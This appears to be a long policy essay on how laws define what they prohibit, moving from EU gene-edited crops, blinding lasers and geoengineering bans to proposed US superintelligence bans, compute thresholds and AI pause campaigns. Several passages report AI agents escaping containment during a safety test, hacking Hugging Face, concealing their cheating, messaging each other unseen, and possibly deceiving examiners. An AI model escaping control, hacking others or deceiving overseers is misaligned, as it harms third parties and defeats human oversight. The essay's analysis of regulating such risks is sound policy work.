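Supporters expect crops that need fewer pesticides, yield more and cope better with a changing climate. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) gives low-gluten wheat as an example and says the rules will make farmers less dependent on imports. These benefits are mostly forecasts. A stronger argument is that two plants with the same DNA should carry the same risk, so there is little reason to assess one for years and let farmers sow the other right away. England had already adopted a similar approach for what it calls precision-bred plants, according to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), and its law also provides for animals.

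Opponents can reply that category 1 includes plants that could occur naturally but almost certainly never would. If a particular mutation arises in one plant in 100 million, two such mutations would arise together by chance in one plant in 10,000 trillion, and an edited tomato may have up to 40 changes. This is a fair objection to calling the plants natural, but a weaker objection to their safety. Conventional breeders also combine rare mutations, by crossing plants over many generations, and the resulting plants don't need a GMO risk assessment.

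The number and length of changes are only a rough guide to risk, because changing one letter can disable a protein, while inserting 25 in an unimportant place may do nothing. But the numerical limits are easier to verify than a forecast of what a plant will do in the field. The Commission can revise them without a new law if the evidence about natural and conventionally bred plants changes, although the European Parliament or the Council can block a revision.

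Labels matter more to the old dispute, because the governments that backed the 1999 halt had demanded them. Under the new regulation, sacks of category 1 seed must be marked "NGT-1" and a public database must list the plants, but food made from them needs no GMO label. Shoppers who want to avoid such food can still buy organic, because organic farmers may not use category 1 plants. Those who cannot afford organic food, or prefer not to buy it, can reasonably complain about the missing label even if every edited plant is safe.

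Small breeders and farmers also worry about patents. A company could patent a trait that looks exactly like one from conventional breeding, and a farmer might grow it unknowingly after pollen drifted from a neighbour's field. The regulation makes applicants disclose the patents they know about, but officials will not verify the disclosures, and patented plants can still qualify for category 1. This gives campaigners who mainly feared corporate control of seed very little protection for now. The Commission must study the effect of patents a year after the first products reach the market and, if it finds serious problems, propose legislation where appropriate.

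### How much of the restriction remains

| Type of plant | GMO risk assessment | GMO label on food | National opt-out from growing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With genes from species it cannot cross with, such as MON810 maize | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited, category 2 | Yes, adapted to the plant | Yes | Yes |
| Edited, category 1 | No | No | No |
| Older random mutagenesis | No | No | No |

The rules for the crops that Europeans campaigned against in the 1990s have barely changed, and the European Union found no sign that they needed adapting. Category 2 plants keep most of the old restrictions, but after its first renewal an authorisation will normally last indefinitely, so opponents will lose the regular chance to contest it that they had under the ten-year limit.

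The restriction on category 1 plants will almost disappear in July 2028, ten years after the Court of Justice extended the GMO rules to gene editing. The technique-based definition gave campaigners about a decade of control that they might not have had under a law based only on a plant's DNA. But it also left them defending a distinction that no laboratory could detect, which probably made that part of the law easier to repeal. Breeders' demand for the technique and the Commission's wish to make European farming more competitive also contributed to the repeal.

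The new rules still treat herbicide-tolerant plants differently depending on the technique used to produce them. The regulation keeps edited herbicide-tolerant plants out of category 1 because farmers who misuse the matching herbicide can cause weeds to become resistant, or may spray more. Its preamble states that this can happen "regardless of the breeding technique". Yet a breeder who produces the same tolerance by soaking seeds in a mutagenic chemical needs no GMO authorisation, even if the plant's DNA is identical to that of an edited plant.

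## Laws that prohibit an outcome or a purpose

An outcome-based definition covers a thing because of what it is or can do. For example, the EU could treat two identical herbicide-tolerant plants alike if its law covered the tolerance regardless of how breeders produced it. A purpose-based definition covers an act because of what the actor intends by it. Both kinds of definition can cover new methods. If new techniques raise the number of dangerous projects from ten a year to 30, a law against the dangerous result covers all 30.

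Germany's 1990 cloning ban refers to the copied genetic information and names no method, so it could apply to the method later used to clone Dolly the sheep. Britain's act of the same year did not prohibit that method. A law that bans an outcome must still define it carefully. A clone also has a little DNA from the egg, so a lawyer could argue that its genetic information is not quite the same as the original's, unless the law counts only nuclear genes, as the Council of Europe's treaty does.

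| Definition | New methods | What an inspector must establish | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | May escape | How somebody made the thing | During the work |
| Outcome | Covered | What the thing is or can do | Often only once it exists |
| Purpose | Covered | What the actor meant to achieve | At any time, if there is evidence |

### Lasers designed to blind

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether that is their only combat function or one of several. If the ban covered only weapons with no other combat function, an army could avoid it by adding a rangefinder to a blinding weapon and classifying it as a rangefinder. Countries that join also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

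The ban applies only to weapons meant to blind the naked eye, or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. This leaves a good deal lawful:

- using a laser that dazzles people for a few minutes
- using a laser to destroy a tank's camera or sights
- blinding somebody by accident with a rangefinder or target marker, provided the army took feasible precautions
- developing a blinding weapon and keeping it in store

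Firing a weapon built to blind people is a breach even if it misses, but blinding a soldier with a rangefinder is not a breach by itself.

These exceptions probably made the treaty possible. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes Michael Matheson, an American delegate, who argued in January 1995 that a ban would do more to hinder legitimate battlefield lasers than to help anybody. Nine months later, governments agreed on a text that did not ban those lasers.

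Members seem to comply with the protocol, but the evidence is limited. By February 2011, 99 countries had joined, and there is no well-documented case of a member using a weapon designed to blind, but nobody inspects their arsenals. Physics Today's *Laser blinding weapons in Iraq* (2006), which summarises a newspaper article, reported that the protocol had no compliance procedures and had not stopped the American military from developing blinding lasers. The protocol's main rule covers only use and transfer, so developing them would not have broken it.

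It can be hard to prove what a weapon is for until it has injured many people. The CIA attributed more than 4,000 Iranian eye injuries in the Iran-Iraq War of 1980 to 1988 to Iraqi lasers, and inferred from the number that Iraq had used some of the lasers specifically to injure people. A government whose lasers blinded only a few dozen soldiers could more easily claim that the injuries were accidental.

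### Three releases into the air

The American state bans on solar geoengineering depend on the purpose of a release. Tennessee's law prohibits intentionally releasing substances or apparatus into the atmosphere "with the express purpose of" affecting temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida's law uses nearly the same words and adds climate to the list.

A cloud-seeding flight is the easiest case. The pilot releases silver iodide to make rain, which is an attempt to affect the weather, so the flight is illegal even though the pilot has no interest in cooling the planet.

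A research balloon is harder to classify. An ordinary weather balloon is an apparatus in the atmosphere, but it is lawful because it only takes measurements. A Make Sunsets balloon carries too little sulphur dioxide to cool anything noticeably, but the company sells "cooling credits", and its advertising would be good evidence of a forbidden purpose.

A balloon experiment like SCoPEx falls between the two, because its team wanted only to study the particles. The state laws do not exempt research, and a prosecutor could argue that the purpose of the whole line of research is cooling. The scientists could reasonably answer that the "express purpose" of this one release was measurement, but few universities would want to test that argument in court.

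These bans allow a power station because its purpose is to generate electricity, although it may affect sunlight far more than any of the balloons. A coal-fired station that emits 10,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year would release 25 million times the 400 g that the SATAN project released. The gas stays in the lower atmosphere and soon falls out, but it also forms a haze that reflects sunlight, as the owner may know. A law against the haze itself would cover the station, so legislators would have had to fight an existing industry to pass it.

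A purpose-based law also gives researchers a reason to relabel their work. An experiment like E-PEACE, which was not labeled geoengineering, could probably go ahead under Tennessee's law as a study of clouds. A company such as Stardust would find relabeling much harder, because it has to tell investors and governments what its particles are for.

### A ban on superintelligence

A purpose-based definition would do little to stop superintelligence. The companies that might build it say they want to cure diseases and make people richer, and most critics who fear losing control of it do not think the danger depends on the builder's motives. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, therefore defines what it bans by what a system can do.

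Accounts of how the bill defines superintelligence differ. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that Sanders and Casar issued three weeks before the full text, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. After the text appeared, Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) described one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. The sponsors may have narrowed the definition between the summary and the bill, because Stan was describing the bill itself and left out systems that only match humans, and also has "most" where the summary had "a broad range".

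The difference could decide whether a system is legal. Suppose a regulator tests a system on 100 tasks, and it does better than a typical adult on 45, equally well on 20 and worse on 35. The first version would ban the system because it matches or exceeds people on 65 tasks, which is surely a broad range. The second would allow it because it exceeds them on only 45, which is not most. None of these accounts specifies which humans to compare the system with, and if the regulator chose leading experts instead of typical adults, the 45 might fall to 10.

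The bill's second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which no regulator can test directly. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objects that a ban on whatever could lead to human extinction would apply too late, because "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". This is a little unfair to definitions based on capability, since a capability exists before anyone uses it, though someone still has to recognise it in time.

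The lawyer proposes prohibiting specific precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself without help or to deceive people systematically. The bill similarly lists six "precursor" characteristics and forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

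Several existing systems probably have at least one of these characteristics:

- Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*
- More than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

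Reason opposes the bill, but the best evidence for its criticism comes from the sponsors, who wrote in their press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If they are right, the bill would make those models illegal to possess.

The bill as worded would take away products that people already use and companies already sell. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems, which can be true of smaller systems that have none of the six characteristics. Supporters could also argue that a ban has to start before superintelligence, since nobody knows how quickly a system that automates research would lead to it.

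The bill punishes reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, which reduces the problem of proving intent. A prosecutor would only have to show that a company ignored a serious risk of building a forbidden system, not that it set out to build one.

### Proxies for danger

People who draft AI rules often use a proxy, something they can measure in advance that roughly corresponds to the danger. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* of March 2023 asked laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. But power has no standard unit of measurement, so a company could read the phrase as higher test scores, more computation or a wider range of skills. The comparison also dates quickly, since a system only slightly better than GPT-4 would be unremarkable in December 2026.

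Computation is easier to measure. Developers train a model by running additions and multiplications, and can estimate the total beforehand from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Stan reports that the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at more than 10^26, according to CongressDocket's summary.

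Draft treaties also limit the hardware. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt work on superintelligence, proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would allow any unmonitored facility to have up to the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI. Sixteen would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At this rate, 16 chips would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 operations.

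The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill numbered S. 4214, would halt the construction of AI data centres, so it has to define one. A site qualifies in either of two ways:

- It develops or operates AI models "at scale".
- It has a capacity of more than 20 megawatts, and either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or uses liquid cooling on the hardware.

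The first test depends on what the building is for, and the bill does not define "at scale". The second test depends on the building's design, so it would cover a 25-megawatt weather-forecasting centre with liquid cooling that ran no AI. It would miss a 19-megawatt AI centre, which only the vague first test would prohibit. If each H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, that centre could hold about 13,600 chips and reach 10^25 operations in about three weeks.

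The lawyer who wanted to ban precursors warns that policymakers will choose computation limits because they are easy to measure, and that companies will then design around them. The lawyer prefers thresholds like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, whereas researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

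### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous capability takes 10^27 operations to train today, the legal limit is 10^25, and better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year. Within five years, a developer could train that capability without exceeding the limit.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Multiple of the limit |
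|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 × 10^24 | 100 |
| 1 | 333 × 10^24 | 33 |
| 2 | 111 × 10^24 | 11 |
| 3 | 37 × 10^24 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 12 × 10^24 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4 × 10^24 | 0.4 |

In the fifth year, a company could train the dangerous system without breaking the law. If the capability needs C operations today, the limit is L, and the number of operations needed falls by a factor of g each year, the limit works for log(C/L) ÷ log(g) years. Here that is log(100) ÷ log(3), or 4.2 years. The limit would last 6.6 years if that number halved each year, and two years if it fell tenfold each year.

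Lowering the limit tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^24, adds only 2.1 years in the first example. To keep the original margin, the regulator would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous value every year. After five years the limit would be about 4 × 10^22, which might also restrict many harmless models.

Companies can also improve a model in ways that a limit on training may not cover. They can let it do more computation when it answers each question, or train a small model on the answers of a large one.

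MIRI would also try to slow improvements in algorithms by restricting research that could lead towards superintelligence. If this reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.2, the limit in the example would last about 25 years instead of four. But research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips. An idea for training models more cheaply could help a hospital as well as a laboratory trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors might have to judge the researchers' purpose.

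### Using a limit to trigger a test

Legislators can combine the two approaches by using the technique to determine what gets reviewed and the outcome to decide the review, roughly as the EU's new plant regulation does. S. 2938 applies this idea to AI. It would require systems above 10^26 operations to enter a government testing programme, and its separate definition of superintelligence refers to long autonomous operation and superhuman performance.

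Suppose developers train 1,000 models a year, and ten of them are dangerous. Fifty of the 1,000 exceed a computation limit, including nine of the dangerous ones. A safety test catches eight of every nine dangerous models and wrongly fails two of every 41 harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban everything above the limit | 9 | 41 | 0 |
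| Test every model | About 9 | About 48 | 1,000 |
| Test only models above the limit | 8 | 2 | 50 |

Testing only the models above the limit stops far fewer harmless models than the outright ban does, but it misses one more dangerous model. Which is better depends on how much damage a single missed model could do. Someone who thinks it could kill everybody would choose the ban, while someone who expects damage on the scale of a serious cyberattack might prefer the test.

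The trigger would also weaken as algorithms improved, so officials would need the power to change it. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress has to approve the change. This requirement protects companies from a regulator who keeps expanding the rules, but the old figure may be obsolete before Congress approves a new one.

A more basic problem is that reviewers can test only a system that exists. The test itself can be dangerous, as the Hugging Face attack showed when it began during a safety exercise. A system that can deceive people may also deceive its examiners. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would require companies to submit plans before development, but this helps only if someone can predict from a plan what the system will be able to do. Sanders and Casar also want the new agency to monitor the most advanced systems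 at every stage and supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence", which would be needed only if someone had already built it.

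## Campaigns to pause advanced AI

The campaign to pause advanced AI began in March 2023 by asking companies to wait six months. Campaigners have since won supporters in Congress, and their most far-reaching demand so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. But the companies they oppose now earn billions of dollars a month.

### From six months to a permanent ban

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised the 2023 letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. More than 1,000 scientists and industry leaders signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies would not pause, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. No leading company paused in response, and Musk founded an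 AI company, xAI, the same year.

PauseAI, an international protest group, also began in 2023. It wants a treaty to halt training of the most capable general-purpose systems. Its first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office, had two participants, according to one of them in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI says it spent less than $600,000 in its first three years while organising in more than 15 countries.

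In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Signers included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause that could expire without any such conditions being met.

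On 28 February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* estimated 300 marchers at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. Some marchers feared extinction, some were illustrators worried about their work, and some were environmentalists worried about data centres' water use.

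A month later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. It would last until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share the economic gains with workers, and protect the environment and household electricity bills. Those laws would have to end the moratorium expressly, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards.

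Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution.

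| Demand | When work could resume | Does the target exist in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter: no models more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months | Yes, many |
| 2025 statement: no superintelligence | After scientific consensus and public support | No |
| March 2026 bill: no new AI data centres | When a new law expressly allows it | Yes, though existing centres could stay |
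| September 2026 bill: pause on advanced AI | When a new department has set rules | Yes |
| September 2026 bill: no superintelligence | Never | No, though some current models probably have forbidden abilities |

### What has become law

None of these demands is law. Fortune reported in September that the ban on superintelligence was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, but unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump could also veto a ban, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. According to Roll Call, he told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

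Other legislators have proposed measures short of a ban. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two representatives introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on AI agents, Common Dreams reported. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December, describes three larger proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, none of which has passed. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

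Some local restrictions have legal force. By March 2026, more than 100 American communities had enacted moratoriums on data centres, and 12 states were considering statewide ones. Each applies only within its own territory, so a developer can build elsewhere. Many residents object more to the building than to the AI inside it. In October, Britain had no law specifically regulating AI, according to a parliamentary report cited in CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

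The US government has, however, taken models off the market without a pause law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces a shift in the administration's attitude back to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. National security concerns therefore probably contributed more to this restriction than protest did.

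### How much is still unbuilt

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, while superintelligence would do it better. If Brockman was right, superintelligence had still not been built, but the sponsors' first summary of their bill would have covered Astra because the summary included systems that match humans.

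Brockman was selling a product, but mathematicians and computer scientists have supplied stronger evidence of what such models can do. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, three computer scientists in November credited a later version of Astra with the main ideas behind a faster method of finding the cheapest way to connect a network.

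AI has done less well at inventing ways to improve itself. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test of whether two models could match a recent training method, developed by humans, that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Newer, better models were available by then. AI can therefore exceed leading experts on some problems and fall well short of them on others, which is why people disagree about how close superintelligence is.

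The campaign's demand for a ban on superintelligence still concerns a technology that has not been deployed, but its demand for a pause on advanced AI does not, since companies already sell advanced systems. Joseph Miller, director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that his group is asking for something easier than climate campaigners are, because nobody has to stop using energy and companies only have to refrain from developing the next generation of AI. This makes the demand easier for the public to accept, but it has to be met before companies release that generation, and the models that the 2023 letter was meant to prevent are already ordinary products.

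### What the companies stand to lose

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. The quarter's revenue was more than seven times what the world spent on genetically modified seed in 1999. At that rate, Anthropic takes in as much in about five minutes as PauseAI spent in three years.

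Anthropic's employees, investors and suppliers were already gaining from AI and would fight to keep those gains, although the company itself was arguably not yet profiting. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the previous one. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly because of an accounting charge.

Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion, mainly on computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the plan depends on rapid growth, which probably depends on better models. A pause could therefore ruin the plan even if every existing product stayed on sale. Chipmakers, builders and power companies expecting some of that money would have reason to oppose a pause too.

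In 2023, Harrison thought AI companies were probably spending less on lobbying than biotechnology companies had in the late 1990s, but warned that this could change. OpenAI was then worth about $30 billion and Anthropic about $5 billion. Anthropic now earns more than three times that $5 billion in a single quarter, so the comparison is no longer very reassuring for campaigners.

Demand for AI is also strong, with more than a billion people using it. In this respect, AI is closer to GM animal feed, which Europe continued to import, than to GM seed, which European farmers could do without. But superintelligence is not yet for sale, and people who use today's chatbots may not want it.

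### The summer of 2026

In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* argued that AI had not yet had the kind of event that brings a movement together. It suggested that people liked their new tools too much to be angry about them, and that the dangers felt abstract.

A year later, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test and hacked Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI accepted responsibility five days later. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the test. Reuters later reported that the attack had also compromised a customer of Modal, another technology company.

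The missing safeguards make the incident weaker evidence about how an ordinary product would behave, but their absence does not explain why the containment failed. Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that the agents had reached the internet and were messaging one another. It adds that Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems.

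Support rose most in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and said that AI could cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk above 10% within a decade. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, according to Foot. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported that campaigners took the estimate to Downing Street. Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, said that the government needed to heed such warnings.

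Miller credited Coxon with making the message "click", although the hacking stories had prepared people for it. This fits Harrison's 2023 observation that warnings from well-known experts had changed public perceptions more than driverless car accidents had. Unlike mad cow disease in the GM debate, these triggers concerned the technology that campaigners wanted to stop. Some sceptics dismissed the warnings as marketing, since a company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

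Far fewer people have joined the protests than have signed up online. On 20 October, Irreplaceable, a group that climate, civil rights and union activists launched in August, held a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses. *‘Freeze AI Now’* (KQED, 2026) reports that about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. PauseAI's march in London on 21 November drew about 1,000. If the "tens of thousands" who had signed up in September numbered at least 20,000, there was at most one marcher for every 20 of them. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that hundreds more joined a march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug on 5 December.

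A campaign can still succeed with low turnout, since Harrison found no anti-GM protest of the late 1990s that involved tens of thousands of people. But the GM campaigners could rely on supermarkets' fear of losing customers. AI companies sell to so many kinds of user that a boycott would be harder to organise. Harrison's other reason for doubting boycotts was that the companies were not seeking near-term profit, but this reason has weakened as their revenue has grown.

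### What the polls can show

Americans supported a pause even before these incidents. In 2023 the polling company YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% against. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position, but its result is close to YouGov's.

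People can agree with a pollster about an issue without caring much about it, however. In 2023 fewer than 0.5% of Americans named AI as the most important political issue. Harrison pointed out that equally few named Medicare or Social Security, which politicians would be foolish to ignore. This comparison shows that the question is a poor measure of how much people care, but it doesn't show that they care about AI as much as their pensions.

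These surveys also came before the summer of 2026, so they cannot show whether the incidents changed opinion. A more recent Associated Press poll found that Americans had become more concerned over the past year about AI's effects on the environment. This concern may help campaigns against data centres more than campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

### Companies that promise to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have said they would pause or stop development if their technology became too dangerous for their safeguards. Sanders and Casar say their bill would hold the companies to those promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

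The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he favoured trying to slow AI down if other countries did too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were also pausing. If every company waits for the others, none has to stop, even if all are sincere. A law could bind the American companies at once, but it would not meet the condition that other countries act too.

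OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. It announced a two-week halt to some training in August. On 20 September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that work resumed on 1 October under tighter controls. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

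The September pause lasted 11 days, compared with seven months for the recombinant DNA halt. Both ended when the people who wanted to continue were satisfied with new precautions. OpenAI's pause shows that a leading company can stop its most advanced work for a short time and survive, but it is weak evidence of whether one would stop for years. A security failure caused the pause, so protesters can claim only a small share of the credit, though public alarm that month may have made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as usual.

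### Political allies since 2023

Harrison concluded in 2023 that a pause would be hard to win soon, mainly because the protesters lacked political allies. Few policymakers then saw AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and it was unclear whether any supported a pause. Europe's anti-GM campaigners, by contrast, had Green ministers as allies in several governments.

The first part of that obstacle no longer exists. Sanders is a senator who has twice run for president, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Current employees of AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and an engineer at Google DeepMind, have endorsed their bill. Bannon opposes data centres from the right. In *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, Irreplaceable lists National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Sunrise Movement among its partners.

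These allies still lack the power that the European ministers had. In 1999, five governments could block new GM crops by withholding their votes, because a company needed official consent before it could sell one. American law does not generally require a company to get consent before it trains a more capable model. AI campaigners therefore need a new law to impose a pause. That takes a majority in Congress and the president's signature, and a minority in Congress can block it.

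A law that required approval, such as Schiff's proposal, might therefore help campaigners more than its modest wording suggests, because officials could stop a model by declining to approve it. But they could also approve every model if the president who appointed them wanted to win a race for superintelligence.

The coalition's breadth may cause problems later. At the October walkout, one protester carried a sign reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A government could satisfy that protester with rules on water and still let companies train larger models, much as the EU introduced GM labels and then resumed approvals. PauseAI has tried to guard against this by making one demand and distancing itself from general hostility to AI, although it marches with groups with wider aims.

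### The missing precedent

Many critics doubt that a pause is achievable because no earlier campaign beat an industry with this much money, or one that governments considered so important to national power. GM crops, for example, had little military significance. Trump describes AI as a race with China, and the best downloadable Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones. Casar acknowledges that people in the industry object to a domestic pause without an international agreement.

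PauseAI accepts that the incentives to develop advanced AI are far stronger than those for human cloning, which governments restricted without a mass movement behind them. It concludes that restricting AI will require such a movement. The stronger incentives are a good reason to build one, but they don't show that it would be strong enough to succeed.

Campaigners can reply better by pointing to hardware. Advanced AI depends on chips from a few suppliers, and Harrison thought American control over the supply would make even a unilateral moratorium possible for a while. Europeans who opposed GM crops had no such control over seed. But a pause that relied on controlling chips would weaken as Chinese manufacturers improved and researchers learned to train models with less computation, so it would have to lead to a treaty fairly soon.

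One marcher in London in November cited the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals as a precedent. The treaty shows that rival countries can restrict a profitable industry, but DuPont could sell substitutes for those chemicals. It is much less clear what an AI company would sell instead of a more capable model, though systems for narrow tasks, such as designing drugs, might replace part of the income.

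### Whether to ask for something milder

Demanding a pause may also be politically ineffective, even if a pause would be good policy. The Campaign to Protect Rural England, one of Britain's most effective opponents of housebuilding, talks about the countryside rather than demanding a pause on houses, and it helped shape planning rules that make permission hard to get. AI campaigners could likewise ask for independent audits, published risk assessments and proof of safety before release. If no company could meet those requirements, they would have the same effect as a pause, with more public support. Rethink Priorities found that 70% of Americans wanted AI regulated, 19 percentage points more than supported a pause.

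Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, seems to share some of this concern. He told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that a more measured approach was needed.

Defenders of the blunt demand reply that opponents of GM crops and SCoPEx said plainly what they wanted to stop, and won. An extreme demand can also make a moderate one look reasonable. Extinction Rebellion asked Britain to reach net-zero emissions by 2025, and the government later adopted a target of 2050, though this doesn't prove that the protesters caused it. The milder request is also risky, because companies help write safety rules and may find ways to satisfy them. Campaigners who privately wanted a halt would then have nothing left to ask for.

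The two demands can coexist if different groups make them. A campaigner who believes the next model could kill everyone would also mislead people by asking only for an audit.

### Protest and expert advice

Some people who share PauseAI's fears think its protests may do harm by drawing money and attention away from specialists who advise governments, or by making those specialists look like part of a crowd opposed to all technology. PauseAI lists both risks among its own possible failures. The loss of money is the smaller concern, because PauseAI's funding of less than $600,000 over three years cannot have displaced much. The effect on the specialists' reputation is harder to assess, and a single violent protester could damage it badly.

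PauseAI answers that advice often changes nothing without public pressure. A member of the European Parliament told the group's conference in Brussels in February that she agreed with PauseAI but needed more public support. On this view, experts supply the argument, and voters give politicians a reason to act on it by writing letters and marching. The endorsements from AI company employees also suggest that confrontation has not driven away every sympathetic insider.

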